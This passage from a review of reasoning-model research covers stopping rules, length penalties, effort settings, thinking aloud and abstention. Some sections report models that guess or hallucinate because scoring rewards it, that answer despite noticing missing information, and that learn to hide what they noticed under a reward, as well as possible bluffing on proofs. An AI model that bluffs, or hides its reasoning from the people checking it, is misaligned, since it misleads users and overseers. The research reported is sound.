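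They applied budget forcing to a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. Its GPQA score rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, and its MATH-500 score barely changed. The gains levelled off after about six uses of "Wait", and too many could make the model repeat itself in a loop.

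*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that longer thinking appears to help in this set-up mostly because cutting traces short makes the model worse, so accuracy rises as the length limit is relaxed. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, with the fourth use improving the score and the fifth lowering it.

One reason may be that the value of "Wait" depends on whether the model already has the right answer. In *Beyond Model Scaling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that extending a trace with such words on 200 MATH-500 questions helped before the model had reached the right answer and hurt afterwards. A fixed number of repetitions can't account for this. Their system therefore pauses the model at words like "wait", uses a separate 72-billion-parameter model to judge whether the reasoning is sound and complete, and then instructs the first model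 to stop or continue.

With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, this system scored 7.2 points higher than QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, and its traces were 81% shorter. The limit probably hurt QwQ-32B, which tends to write long traces. The evaluator's repeated reading also adds computation.

Accuracy curves can also mislead a developer into stopping a model too soon. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but Zhou and colleagues found that the traces that kept running over that stretch improved by 8.5 points. The average fell because easy problems finished early, mostly with right answers, and dropped out of the count. In all six models they tested, the traces that kept running improved on average.

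### Early exit

An early-exit rule stops a trace when some signal suggests that the answer is ready. The signal can be the model's confidence in a forced answer, a run of identical forced answers, a probe's estimate that the current answer is correct, or the judgement of a second model. The rule usually stops the trace when the signal passes a threshold.

*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in deciding when to stop by setting a threshold on the current chance of being correct. Suppose two unfinished traces would each give a right answer 10% of the time if stopped now, but one is a few hundred tokens from a solution and the other is stuck. The first should continue and the second should stop, yet any such threshold treats them alike. The paper proves that the best stopping policy can beat the best threshold by an arbitrarily large factor, even when the current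 chance of being correct is known exactly.

Their own system learns to compare stopping with continuing. If A is the accuracy of an answer given now, the best achievable value V at each step satisfies:

V(now) = max{ A, average of [V(next step) − λ × tokens in the next step] }

A small add-on to the network reads the reasoning model's activations at the end of each paragraph and gives a probability of stopping. Only the add-on is trained, and the reasoning model stays unchanged. To train the add-on, the researchers had a reasoning model solve about 40,000 problems, interrupted every trace after each paragraph to force an answer, and graded those answers. The reward for stopping at a given paragraph is A minus λ times the number of tokens written so far.

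The table compares it with trained versions of three other rules on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each rule uses the setting that best balances accuracy and length.

| Stopping rule | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 3,377 | 48.0% | 9,873 |
| Probe for a correct answer | 76.9% | 2,247 | 47.9% | 9,846 |
| Answer predicted to stay the same | 76.6% | 2,348 | 47.5% | 9,500 |
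| Second model's judgement | 76.5% | 2,027 | 45.3% | 8,602 |
| OS-Pruner | 78.1% | 1,325 | 47.1% | 9,190 |

OS-Pruner saved 61% of the tokens on MATH-500 but only 7% on AIME, where the model needed more of its reasoning. It was less successful with gpt-oss-20b, which already writes shorter traces. It saved 35% of that model's tokens on MATH-500, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.4%.

These savings depend on forcing the model to give a bare answer as soon as the trace ends. When Ehab and colleagues let models write freely after a very early stop, the distilled models made up for it by reasoning in the final answer, but gpt-oss-20b did not.

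Early exit can also work without an answer key. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a stopping rule for models that take actions. The rule is rewarded for stopping when the model would already take the same action as it would after its full reasoning. The reward is multiplied by a factor γ at each checkpoint. If γ is 0.98, waiting up to five more checkpoints is worthwhile if it raises the chance of agreement from 80% to 90%. A weakness of this target is that it also rewards agreement on a wrong action.

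Stopping early seems to offer only a small possible gain in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a perfect rule, one given the right answers, would have saved 39% of the tokens on held-out MATH-500 problems but raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. That is two more right answers for each model, out of 110 and 80 traces respectively. None of the 44 practical settings they tried on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. A rule that stopped when successive answers agreed cut tokens by 42% but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%.

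### A limit on false stops

Most early-exit rules give no guarantee about how often they will interrupt good reasoning. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a rule that uses only the text of the trace. The rule counts occurrences of 102 phrases that express doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, it divides the count by the length of the trace so far.

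To set the threshold, they run the model on ordinary, answerable questions and record each trace's highest score. With 99 traces and a permitted false-stop rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. The rule will then mistakenly stop at most 5% of new answerable questions from the same source, whatever the distribution of scores. This guarantee doesn't hold if the questions change.

On four mathematics tests, most of them unlike the questions used to set the threshold, the rule wrongly stopped the model on 2.6% to 5.5% of answerable questions. When the same procedure used a measure of the model's confidence instead, the error rate was 2% to 20%. The rule saved 41% to 70% of tokens, but only on questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, the kind it was designed for. The researchers say the rule suits commercial models because it needs no access to the network's internals.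 But it does need the reasoning trace, which OpenAI, for one, does not show to developers.

### Length penalties

Training can also teach a model to write shorter traces by itself. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this on a 4-billion-parameter model. The shortest correct attempt in each group earned a bonus of 0.2, a correct attempt twice as long earned 0.1, and wrong attempts earned no bonus. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 56.9%, almost the same as with ordinary GRPO (57.0%), but accuracy on AIME 2024 was lower, at 58.5% compared with 61.8%.

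A length penalty inside the reward can have a much larger effect than its size suggests, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct, and a small penalty gives the four short ones a reward of 0.99 and the four long ones 0.97. The short attempts then get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, so the long correct attempts are penalized as heavily as wrong answers would be in a group that was half right. The DRPO method avoids this by handling the length reward for correct attempts separately from wrong ones.

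Ehab and colleagues tested a version of the 7-billion-parameter distilled model trained with DRPO's heaviest length penalty. Its MATH-500 traces averaged 1,096 tokens, compared with 3,377 for the original model, and accuracy rose from 77.4% to 85.6%. Part of the rise may come from the forced answers, which lowered the original model's score when it left some of the work for the final answer. On AIME, the trained model used 56% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 48.0% to 44.4%.

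Other methods also trade accuracy for shorter traces. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) compares four of them on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They cut the average trace from 4,882 tokens to between 2,563 and 2,973, and accuracy fell from 83.2% to between 80.4% and 82.0%. The paper's own training method, SAGE-GRPO, reached 84.8% with 2,915 tokens, so shortening traces doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

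### Credit for part of a trace

A length penalty makes all reasoning more expensive, whether it helps or not. Lee and colleagues tried to discourage only the harmful part. Their method, DASH, relies on the fact that models often state an answer in the trace and then go on reasoning. A program finds these statements, compares each one with the known answer, and divides the trace at those points:

- A segment that ends in a right answer gets a positive advantage, which shrinks each time the model merely confirms the same answer.
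- A segment that ends in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, which grows to as much as three times its initial size by the end of the segment.
- The text before the first stated answer gets a small positive advantage if the model found the right answer and later lost it. If the model never found it, this text gets none.

Suppose that a trace derives the right answer, then doubts it and ends with a wrong one, and that GRPO would give every token an advantage of −0.58. DASH gives the derivation about +0.06, while the doubting segment gets −0.58 at its start and −1.74 at its end. Such a trace also earns partial credit, which shrinks the longer the trace continues after abandoning the right answer. This partial credit mattered most; without it, average accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 54.6%, below the 55.7% the model scored before training.

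| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of each attempt. The average gains were small, and the best version did worse than plain Dr. GRPO on AIME 2025. The gain was larger for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, which improved from 45.4% to 49.5%.

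Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO left the average length almost unchanged (within 0.03%), but explicit changes of approach fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace. The model apparently learned to reason for as long while changing direction less often. DASH needs answers that a program can find in the trace and check, so it suits mathematics and some programming tasks.

### What effort settings do

Commercial developers publish little about how their models learn to stop thinking, but their documentation describes what users can control. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much. It may answer a simple factual question immediately, but it writes a long trace for a difficult bug. A developer using Claude can shift this decision with an effort setting or an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating."

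Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for its newest models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The guide describes effort as a signal that influences behaviour rather than a token budget. At low effort, the model still thinks about hard problems, but less than at higher levels. A separate hard limit covers the trace and the reply together, so a long trace can leave too little room for the answer.

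At lower effort settings, Claude also makes fewer tool calls, and Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check during long tasks. The setting barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies. Anthropic advises developers to start with high on that model because it already provides most of the gain in ability. Gains above high are uneven, and max often adds little to xhigh. Users can't turn thinking off on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*.

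Anthropic's guides do not explain how its models learn to respond to these levels. One known method, used by DeepSeek, is to combine specialists trained with different length penalties. Asking a model to think more can have only a loose effect on how long it reasons. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) combined prompts such as "think harder" with stated budgets on earlier models, and found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the length of the reasoning.

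Claude can also think between tool calls, which is called interleaved thinking. After each search or test run, it can reason about the result before it acts again. A long trace at the start can't replace this, because the tool results aren't available yet. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, developers can choose the "between_tools" mode, in which the model starts without a trace and thinks only after it has begun using tools.

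### Speaking before the thinking is finished

In a spoken conversation, a long reasoning trace leaves the user waiting in silence, so some systems alternate between thinking and speaking. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems that do this. STITCH alternates in chunks, and Mini-Omni-Reasoner alternates token by token. Both follow a fixed schedule, so the speech can run out before the model has finished thinking.

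Ao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built a system that reasons and speaks at the same time. A 7-billion-parameter model reasons in text while a separate module with 0.5 billion parameters makes short remarks. The first remark comes after the question, before any reasoning. Later ones come when the main model reaches a preliminary conclusion, or when the speech runs out before the reasoning ends. Once the reasoning ends, the system cancels any remarks it hasn't begun, finishes the current one and gives its answer.

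The system keeps the remarks consistent with the answer in three ways. The small module receives the question, its own earlier remarks and the main model's internal activations up to that point. Before the main model writes its final answer, the system adds all the remarks made so far to the end of the trace. When preparing the training data, the researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 lightly rewrite the final answers to fit the preceding remarks.

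On spoken arithmetic problems, thinking aloud reduced the average silence from 12.8 seconds to 0.4. Accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for a version that thought in silence and 74.5% for one that didn't reason. The remarks delayed the answer by about 4 seconds, because the system had to finish speaking them. Without the rule for cancelling and adding remarks, the delay was about 20 seconds. In a test on 50 problems, listeners preferred the talking version to the silent one 85% of the time.

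A wrong remark is harder to deal with. In one of the paper's examples, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet its owner rows, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The model misreads this as 64 feet and says so aloud. Because the model spoke early, the user can correct the mistake in time, and the model reaches the right answer of 16 litres instead of the 12.8 that its misreading would have given. But the researchers only simulated this exchange, since the system can't yet handle interruptions.

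If the user doesn't notice the mistake, the model may still find it later in its trace, but it can no longer correct it in private. It must either contradict what it said or fit its answer to the mistake. The training favours answers that agree with earlier remarks, and because DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the answers to match the remarks, the model probably saw few examples of taking a remark back. Ao and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. On problems with several steps, where an early remark has more chances to be wrong, accuracy was 83.6% with thinking aloud and 85.6% without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

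## When should a model say that it does not know?

When a model finishes thinking, it may still have no good answer, and it must then either guess or abstain. The better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Most tests, and most of the rewards developers use in training, count only right answers.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

An accuracy score gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under any such scoring, some guess beats abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. They reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth may rate an abstention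 below an answer that contains factual errors. A developer who picks the model version with the best scores will tend to pick one that guesses.

Base models hallucinate, or state falsehoods confidently, even before anyone tests them for accuracy. A base model imitates its training text, so when someone asks for an obscure person's birthday, it writes a date. Kalai and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, the share of facts a base model gets wrong is at least about as large as the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know instead, but an accuracy score gives developers no reason to do this.

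A later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right. Its guesses on the questions it had previously declined were correct only about 9% of the time, so it had usually been right to decline.

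### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t and score each response as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- an abstention earns 0
- a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero exactly when p is above t, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 points for t = 0.75, and the 2026 version has 3.) With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5, both below the zero they would get by never answering.

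Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that existing tests should adopt this practice. If testers keep the penalty secret, either a cautious model or a bold one can come out ahead, depending on the penalty they chose. If they state it, one model can do best at every penalty by adjusting when it answers.

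They tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of early 2026. The first three columns of figures come from runs in which the models were not told about a penalty. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a penalty of 1, not stated | Score with a penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
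| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when they knew the penalty. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which means they still answered many questions they should have skipped.

The researchers also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. When the question did not mention a penalty, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the remedy. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

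This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause models to guess, because the researchers did not train a model under each kind of scoring and compare the results.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also has a practical weakness, because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore does not give the products it tests, which answer from retrieved documents, the scoring rule, so the score reflects their default behaviour. Its penalty of 4 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) instead extends the use of stated payoffs from tests to everyday use, leaving the model unchanged and adding the payoffs to the prompt with instructions that favour truthfulness and humility.

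Heavy penalties for wrong answers also magnify grading mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a right answer can fail an exact-match check because the list of accepted answers is incomplete. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model that is right 95% of the time has an expected score of 0.50 per answer. If the grader rejects one in twenty of its right answers, that score falls to about 0.03, and a slightly less accurate model would learn to abstain.

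### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The same rule can serve as a reward in training. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight attempts at one question, two are right, four are wrong and two abstain. An ordinary outcome reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same advantage, −0.58. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, right answers get +1.51, abstentions +0.30 and wrong answers −0.90. Training then favours abstaining on this question, which is correct at a threshold of 50% because only two of the six answers were right.

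A model trained with one penalty learns one threshold, however, and a medical question may call for a higher one than a pub quiz. A more flexible approach is to train the model to report a calibrated confidence, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Each application can then set its own threshold. A standard way to reward this subtracts the squared error of the reported confidence q:

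reward = y − (y − q)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 60% but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. Because p² grows with p, the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

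Small changes to the formula can spoil this. If the reward subtracted the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the same model would do best by reporting 100%. DeepSeek trained its proof-writing model with an absolute difference, but that model was predicting a grade for its proof, not a probability.

Some methods infer confidence from the model's own probabilities instead of asking it for a number. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from documents or say "I don't know", uses the average probability of the tokens in the response. This takes no extra computation, but predictable wording can keep the average high even when the fact that matters has a low probability. If 19 tokens in a sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the one that names the year has 0.2, the average is still 0.95.

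### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

All these rewards require someone to know which answers are right. When a question leaves out something essential, a model can often detect the problem, but it is hard to make the model act on it. Li and Gu (2026) studied this in *AbstentionOPSD* with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used 404 questions that could not be answered as written and 340 that could, most of them in mathematics and the rest in history and science.

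Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on only 47.0% of the 404 unanswerable questions. A separate model, which did not see the final answers, judged that 316 of the reasoning traces identified what was missing. Qwen3-4B still answered 135 of those 316 questions (42.7%), which account for about 63% of its failures to abstain. These are choice failures, because the reasoning had already correctly concluded that the question had no answer.

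One question is how much a man paid for six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour. Qwen3-4B wrote in its trace that there was not enough information, because the question did not include the number of sessions or their length. It then reasoned that the user probably expected a number, assumed one hour a week, and replied $750.

That reply counted as a failure even though it told the user about the assumption. The 42.7% therefore includes some answers that disclosed the gap, but Li and Gu do not report how many. Some users would find an estimate with a clear warning more useful than a refusal.

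Their training method, AbstentionOPSD, is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an added instruction to answer if the question can be answered from the information given and to abstain if it cannot. The student gets the question without the instruction, and training reduces the average difference between the two models' predictions on the student's attempts:

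L(θ) = average over attempts y of (1/T) × Σₜ D( π_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the question, c is the instruction, T is the number of tokens in the attempt, π_θ gives the student's predictions, π₀ gives the teacher's, and D is the divergence between them. Dividing by T stops long, circular traces from dominating the update. The method doesn't need correct answers or labels for which questions are answerable.

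Li and Gu applied it to a single problem: how much does a 36-minute payphone call cost if the price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes? The problem leaves out the initial price. The student made 32 attempts per update for ten updates. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Right on answerable questions | Correct abstention on unanswerable ones | Wrongful abstention | Tokens on unanswerable questions |
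|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 4,524 |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1,647 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% | 1,427 |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 89.1% | 83.4% | 1.2% | 1,632 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% | 2,117 |

Training on the payphone problem cut the cases where the model identified a gap and answered anyway from 135 to 16. That drop accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in abstention. A probe on the network's activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training, scoring 0.957 and then 0.955, where 0.5 is chance. Both results suggest that the model mostly learned to act on something it could already detect.

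The 8-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount, from 47.8% to 85.9%. The smallest model gained less, from 53.5% to 64.1%, and did better with the instruction alone (69.6%).

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many of users' questions are unanswerable. In the test, more than half were. If every correct response counts the same, the trained 4-billion-parameter model beats the untrained model given the instruction only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. Below that, the trained model loses more correct answers than it gains in correct abstentions.

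Control experiments support the claim that the missing information matters, though less clearly than Li and Gu conclude. When they restored the initial price, so that the call cost $8, training on the problem produced no gain (45.8%). But training on an ordinary, solvable problem about picking apples raised correct abstention to 60.9%, so some of the effect does not require a missing premise. Five short templates without numbers, such as a question about which option an unstated rule selected, raised correct abstention to 76.7% on average.

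The payphone problem also did unusually well. Li and Gu ranked 599 possible training problems by how much student and teacher disagree at the start, and this one came 541st. Four problems from the top and middle of the ranking produced correct abstention rates of 80% to 83%. These rates are probably a better guide to what a single example can do.

### Reasoning models compared with people

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested whether people have the same difficulty. They recruited 126 participants and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then judged whether six mathematics or common-sense questions had a definite answer. People recognised unanswerable questions at well above chance, though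 less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about as long on both.

The researchers then tested seven reasoning models on 1,000 questions, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. All seven abstained less reliably than people did. Their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though the models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter.

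The instruction-tuned counterparts of these models, which had not been trained to write long traces, showed the opposite pattern and did better at abstaining than at answering. This result came from four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. This is plausible because an outcome reward on solvable problems never rewards abstention, but the two models in a pair can also differ in other aspects of their training.

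Their remedy is a reward called SURE, which they used with GRPO on three 4-billion-parameter models and one with 8 billion:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here a is 1 for a correct response, including a correct abstention, and 0 otherwise. The trace has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and then abstains earns 0.63. If it stops after 12 sentences instead, it earns 0.92.

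When no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero. A model that never mentions the missing information and answers wrongly therefore scores 0.5, while one that mentions it in sentence 10 of 40 and answers anyway scores only 0.13. This could train a model not to mention missing information, much as Google's accidental penalty trained a model not to mention shortcuts. There is no sign that this effect dominated, since abstention improved and most of the models still mentioned the missing information at about the same point.

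According to the paper's summary, SURE improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made traces 44% shorter. The body gives a gain of 17.5 percentage points, which seems to be the average across SURE and two simpler rewards, one that rewarded only correct responses and one that added a length penalty. The first two columns of figures below cover the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and questions with false premises. The trace lengths cover all four models on the full test set.

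| Reward | Correct abstention | Right on answerable questions | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 69% | 72% | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Correct responses only | 85% | 69% | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Correct responses and length penalty | 84% | 64% | 243 | 275 |
| SURE | 77% | 72% | 591 | 689 |

A simple reward for correct abstention improved abstention more than SURE did. SURE's advantage is that it shortened the traces without reducing the number of questions the smaller models answered correctly on this test. Across all four models and both sources of questions, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points with SURE, 2 with the simple reward and 9 with the length penalty.

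Another experiment compared SURE with a form of early stopping, in which a probe ends the trace and prompts the model to abstain once a question looks unanswerable. On Qwen3-4B, the probe left correct abstention unchanged at 79%, while SURE raised it to 83%. But SURE also wrongly declined 18% of answerable questions, which is a lot for a gain of four percentage points. The probe wrongly declined 33%.

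### Missing information and missing ability

A careful reader can see when a question lacks information. When a question asks for an obscure birthday or the proof of a hard theorem, the answer exists, but the model has to judge whether it can find it. A model could become good at spotting incomplete questions without becoming better at recognising its own limits.

Li and Gu's results suggest that this is what happened. If training on the payphone problem had taught Qwen3-4B a general sense of when to hold back, its new abstentions on answerable questions should have replaced wrong answers. The reported percentages imply these counts for the 340 answerable questions:

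| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 308 | 0 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 296 | 11 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 313 | 0 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 303 | 9 | 28 |

In both models, abstentions rose by about as much as right answers fell, and wrong answers hardly changed. These are net totals from one attempt per question, so some wrong answers may have become abstentions while some abstentions became wrong answers. Li and Gu also report that further training increases wrongful abstention on difficult science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can look like a missing premise.

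A model that abstains when one kind of information is missing may still answer when another kind is. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, asked 50 people to write questions for a household robot and found that 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked something the robot would need. They then tested models on 1,636 such questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 43%, compared with 91% for people. Gemini abstained on 86% of questions about facts the video did not show, such as a room's exact area, but on only 4% of questions that could refer to more than one object, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with two. Models fine-tuned on such questions learned to rely on cues in the wording. These models are a year old, and newer ones may do better.

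Reasoning may affect the two abilities in opposite ways. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its 2025 paper, states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. But in Tsvilodub and colleagues' comparison, the reasoning models were more likely to answer incomplete questions.

Language models still often guessed on factual questions in 2026. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April, correctly answered 57% of the questions in a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. That means it gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining questions instead of abstaining. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would score +20 per hundred questions, but with a penalty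 of 3 points, −54. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

A stronger version of the same model behaved differently on a hard proof. The sum-product conjecture is that any finite set A of numbers has close to |A|² distinct pairwise sums or close to |A|² distinct pairwise products, where |A| is the size of the set. Four mathematicians disproved it for real numbers in 2026. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) asked the model to prove that, for some constant c > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets for which both counts are at most |A|^(2−c). OpenAI had released the model before the human proof appeared, and Huang switched off web search.

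Each of eight trials had three rounds: plan a proof, write it out in full, then check it for errors and present a complete version. Seven trials produced correct proofs. In the other, the model started with an unpromising plan and did not find a correct proof. It used 56,400 reasoning tokens in the final round, compared with an average of 17,400 in the successful trials, then identified the unresolved gap instead of presenting the argument as a finished proof.

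Here the model's search failed, but it then made a good choice about what to say. This contrasts with DeepSeek's finding that models trained on final answers often approved faulty proofs. One difference from the factual questions may explain the result. The model can find the gap in a failed proof by rereading the written argument, just as it can see that the payphone question lacks a price, but rereading a trace does not show whether a birthday is wrong.

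The prompts probably helped too, since the first included a request to state every remaining gap precisely and the last included a request to look for errors. But the model had information that the theorem was true and that Huang wanted a complete proof, which could have encouraged it to bluff. One case is weak evidence of how often the model would admit a failure, because even a model that admitted only one failure in twenty would have a 5% chance of admitting this one.

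## Can a model learn this where answers cannot be checked?

An outcome reward works only if someone can say which answers are right. A program can compare a number with an answer key or run code on test cases, but it cannot check whether a short story is good or a reply to a worried patient is helpful. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended requests of this kind make up 56% of language model use.

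Search failures and choice failures are also harder to tell apart without a correct answer. A draft can still contain a better reply than the one the user receives, but someone has to judge which is better. Training on open-ended tasks therefore uses a judge, usually another language model, instead of an answer key, and the model learns to produce whatever that judge rewards.

### Thought Preference Optimization

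An early attempt to train private reasoning this way came from researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) introduced Thought Preference Optimization, which they applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions:

1. A prompt tells the model to write its thoughts and then, after a fixed marker, its response. One version of the prompt leaves the thoughts open, and another asks for a draft and an evaluation of it.
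2. The model writes eight such outputs for each instruction.
3. A program removes the thoughts, and a judge model scores only the responses.
4. The best and worst responses, each with its thoughts put back, form a training pair.
5. Training makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one.

The researchers repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new instructions in each. They hid the thoughts from the judge partly because no available judge could evaluate thoughts, and partly because the user benefits only from the response. As with an outcome reward, training rewards the thoughts only through the responses they lead to.

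Judges tend to favour long responses, so the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the score. They measured both score and length in standard deviations from the average of the eight outputs. With the strongest penalty they usually used, 0.5, a response that scores one standard deviation above average but is two standard deviations longer than average gets no net credit.

Two tests of general requests measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's response to a reference response:

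| Version of the model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, answering directly | 24.9% | 20.6% |
| Before training, thinking first | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| Trained to answer directly | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Trained to think first | 52.5% | 37.3% |

Before this training, thinking made the model worse. The paper attributes this to the model's developers, who had heavily optimised it for direct answers. After two or three rounds, the thinking version usually caught up.

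The advantage over direct answers was small and depended on the set-up. The two best scores came from different rounds of training. With a different judge and machine-written instructions, the thinking version ended at 24.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 33.2% for direct answers.

The researchers also compared the two trained versions on 20 types of request. Thinking helped with marketing, health and translation, which people do not usually consider reasoning tasks. But the ranking of the types varied greatly with the judge and the prompt. Only a few types, including mathematics, translation and reasoning, improved consistently.

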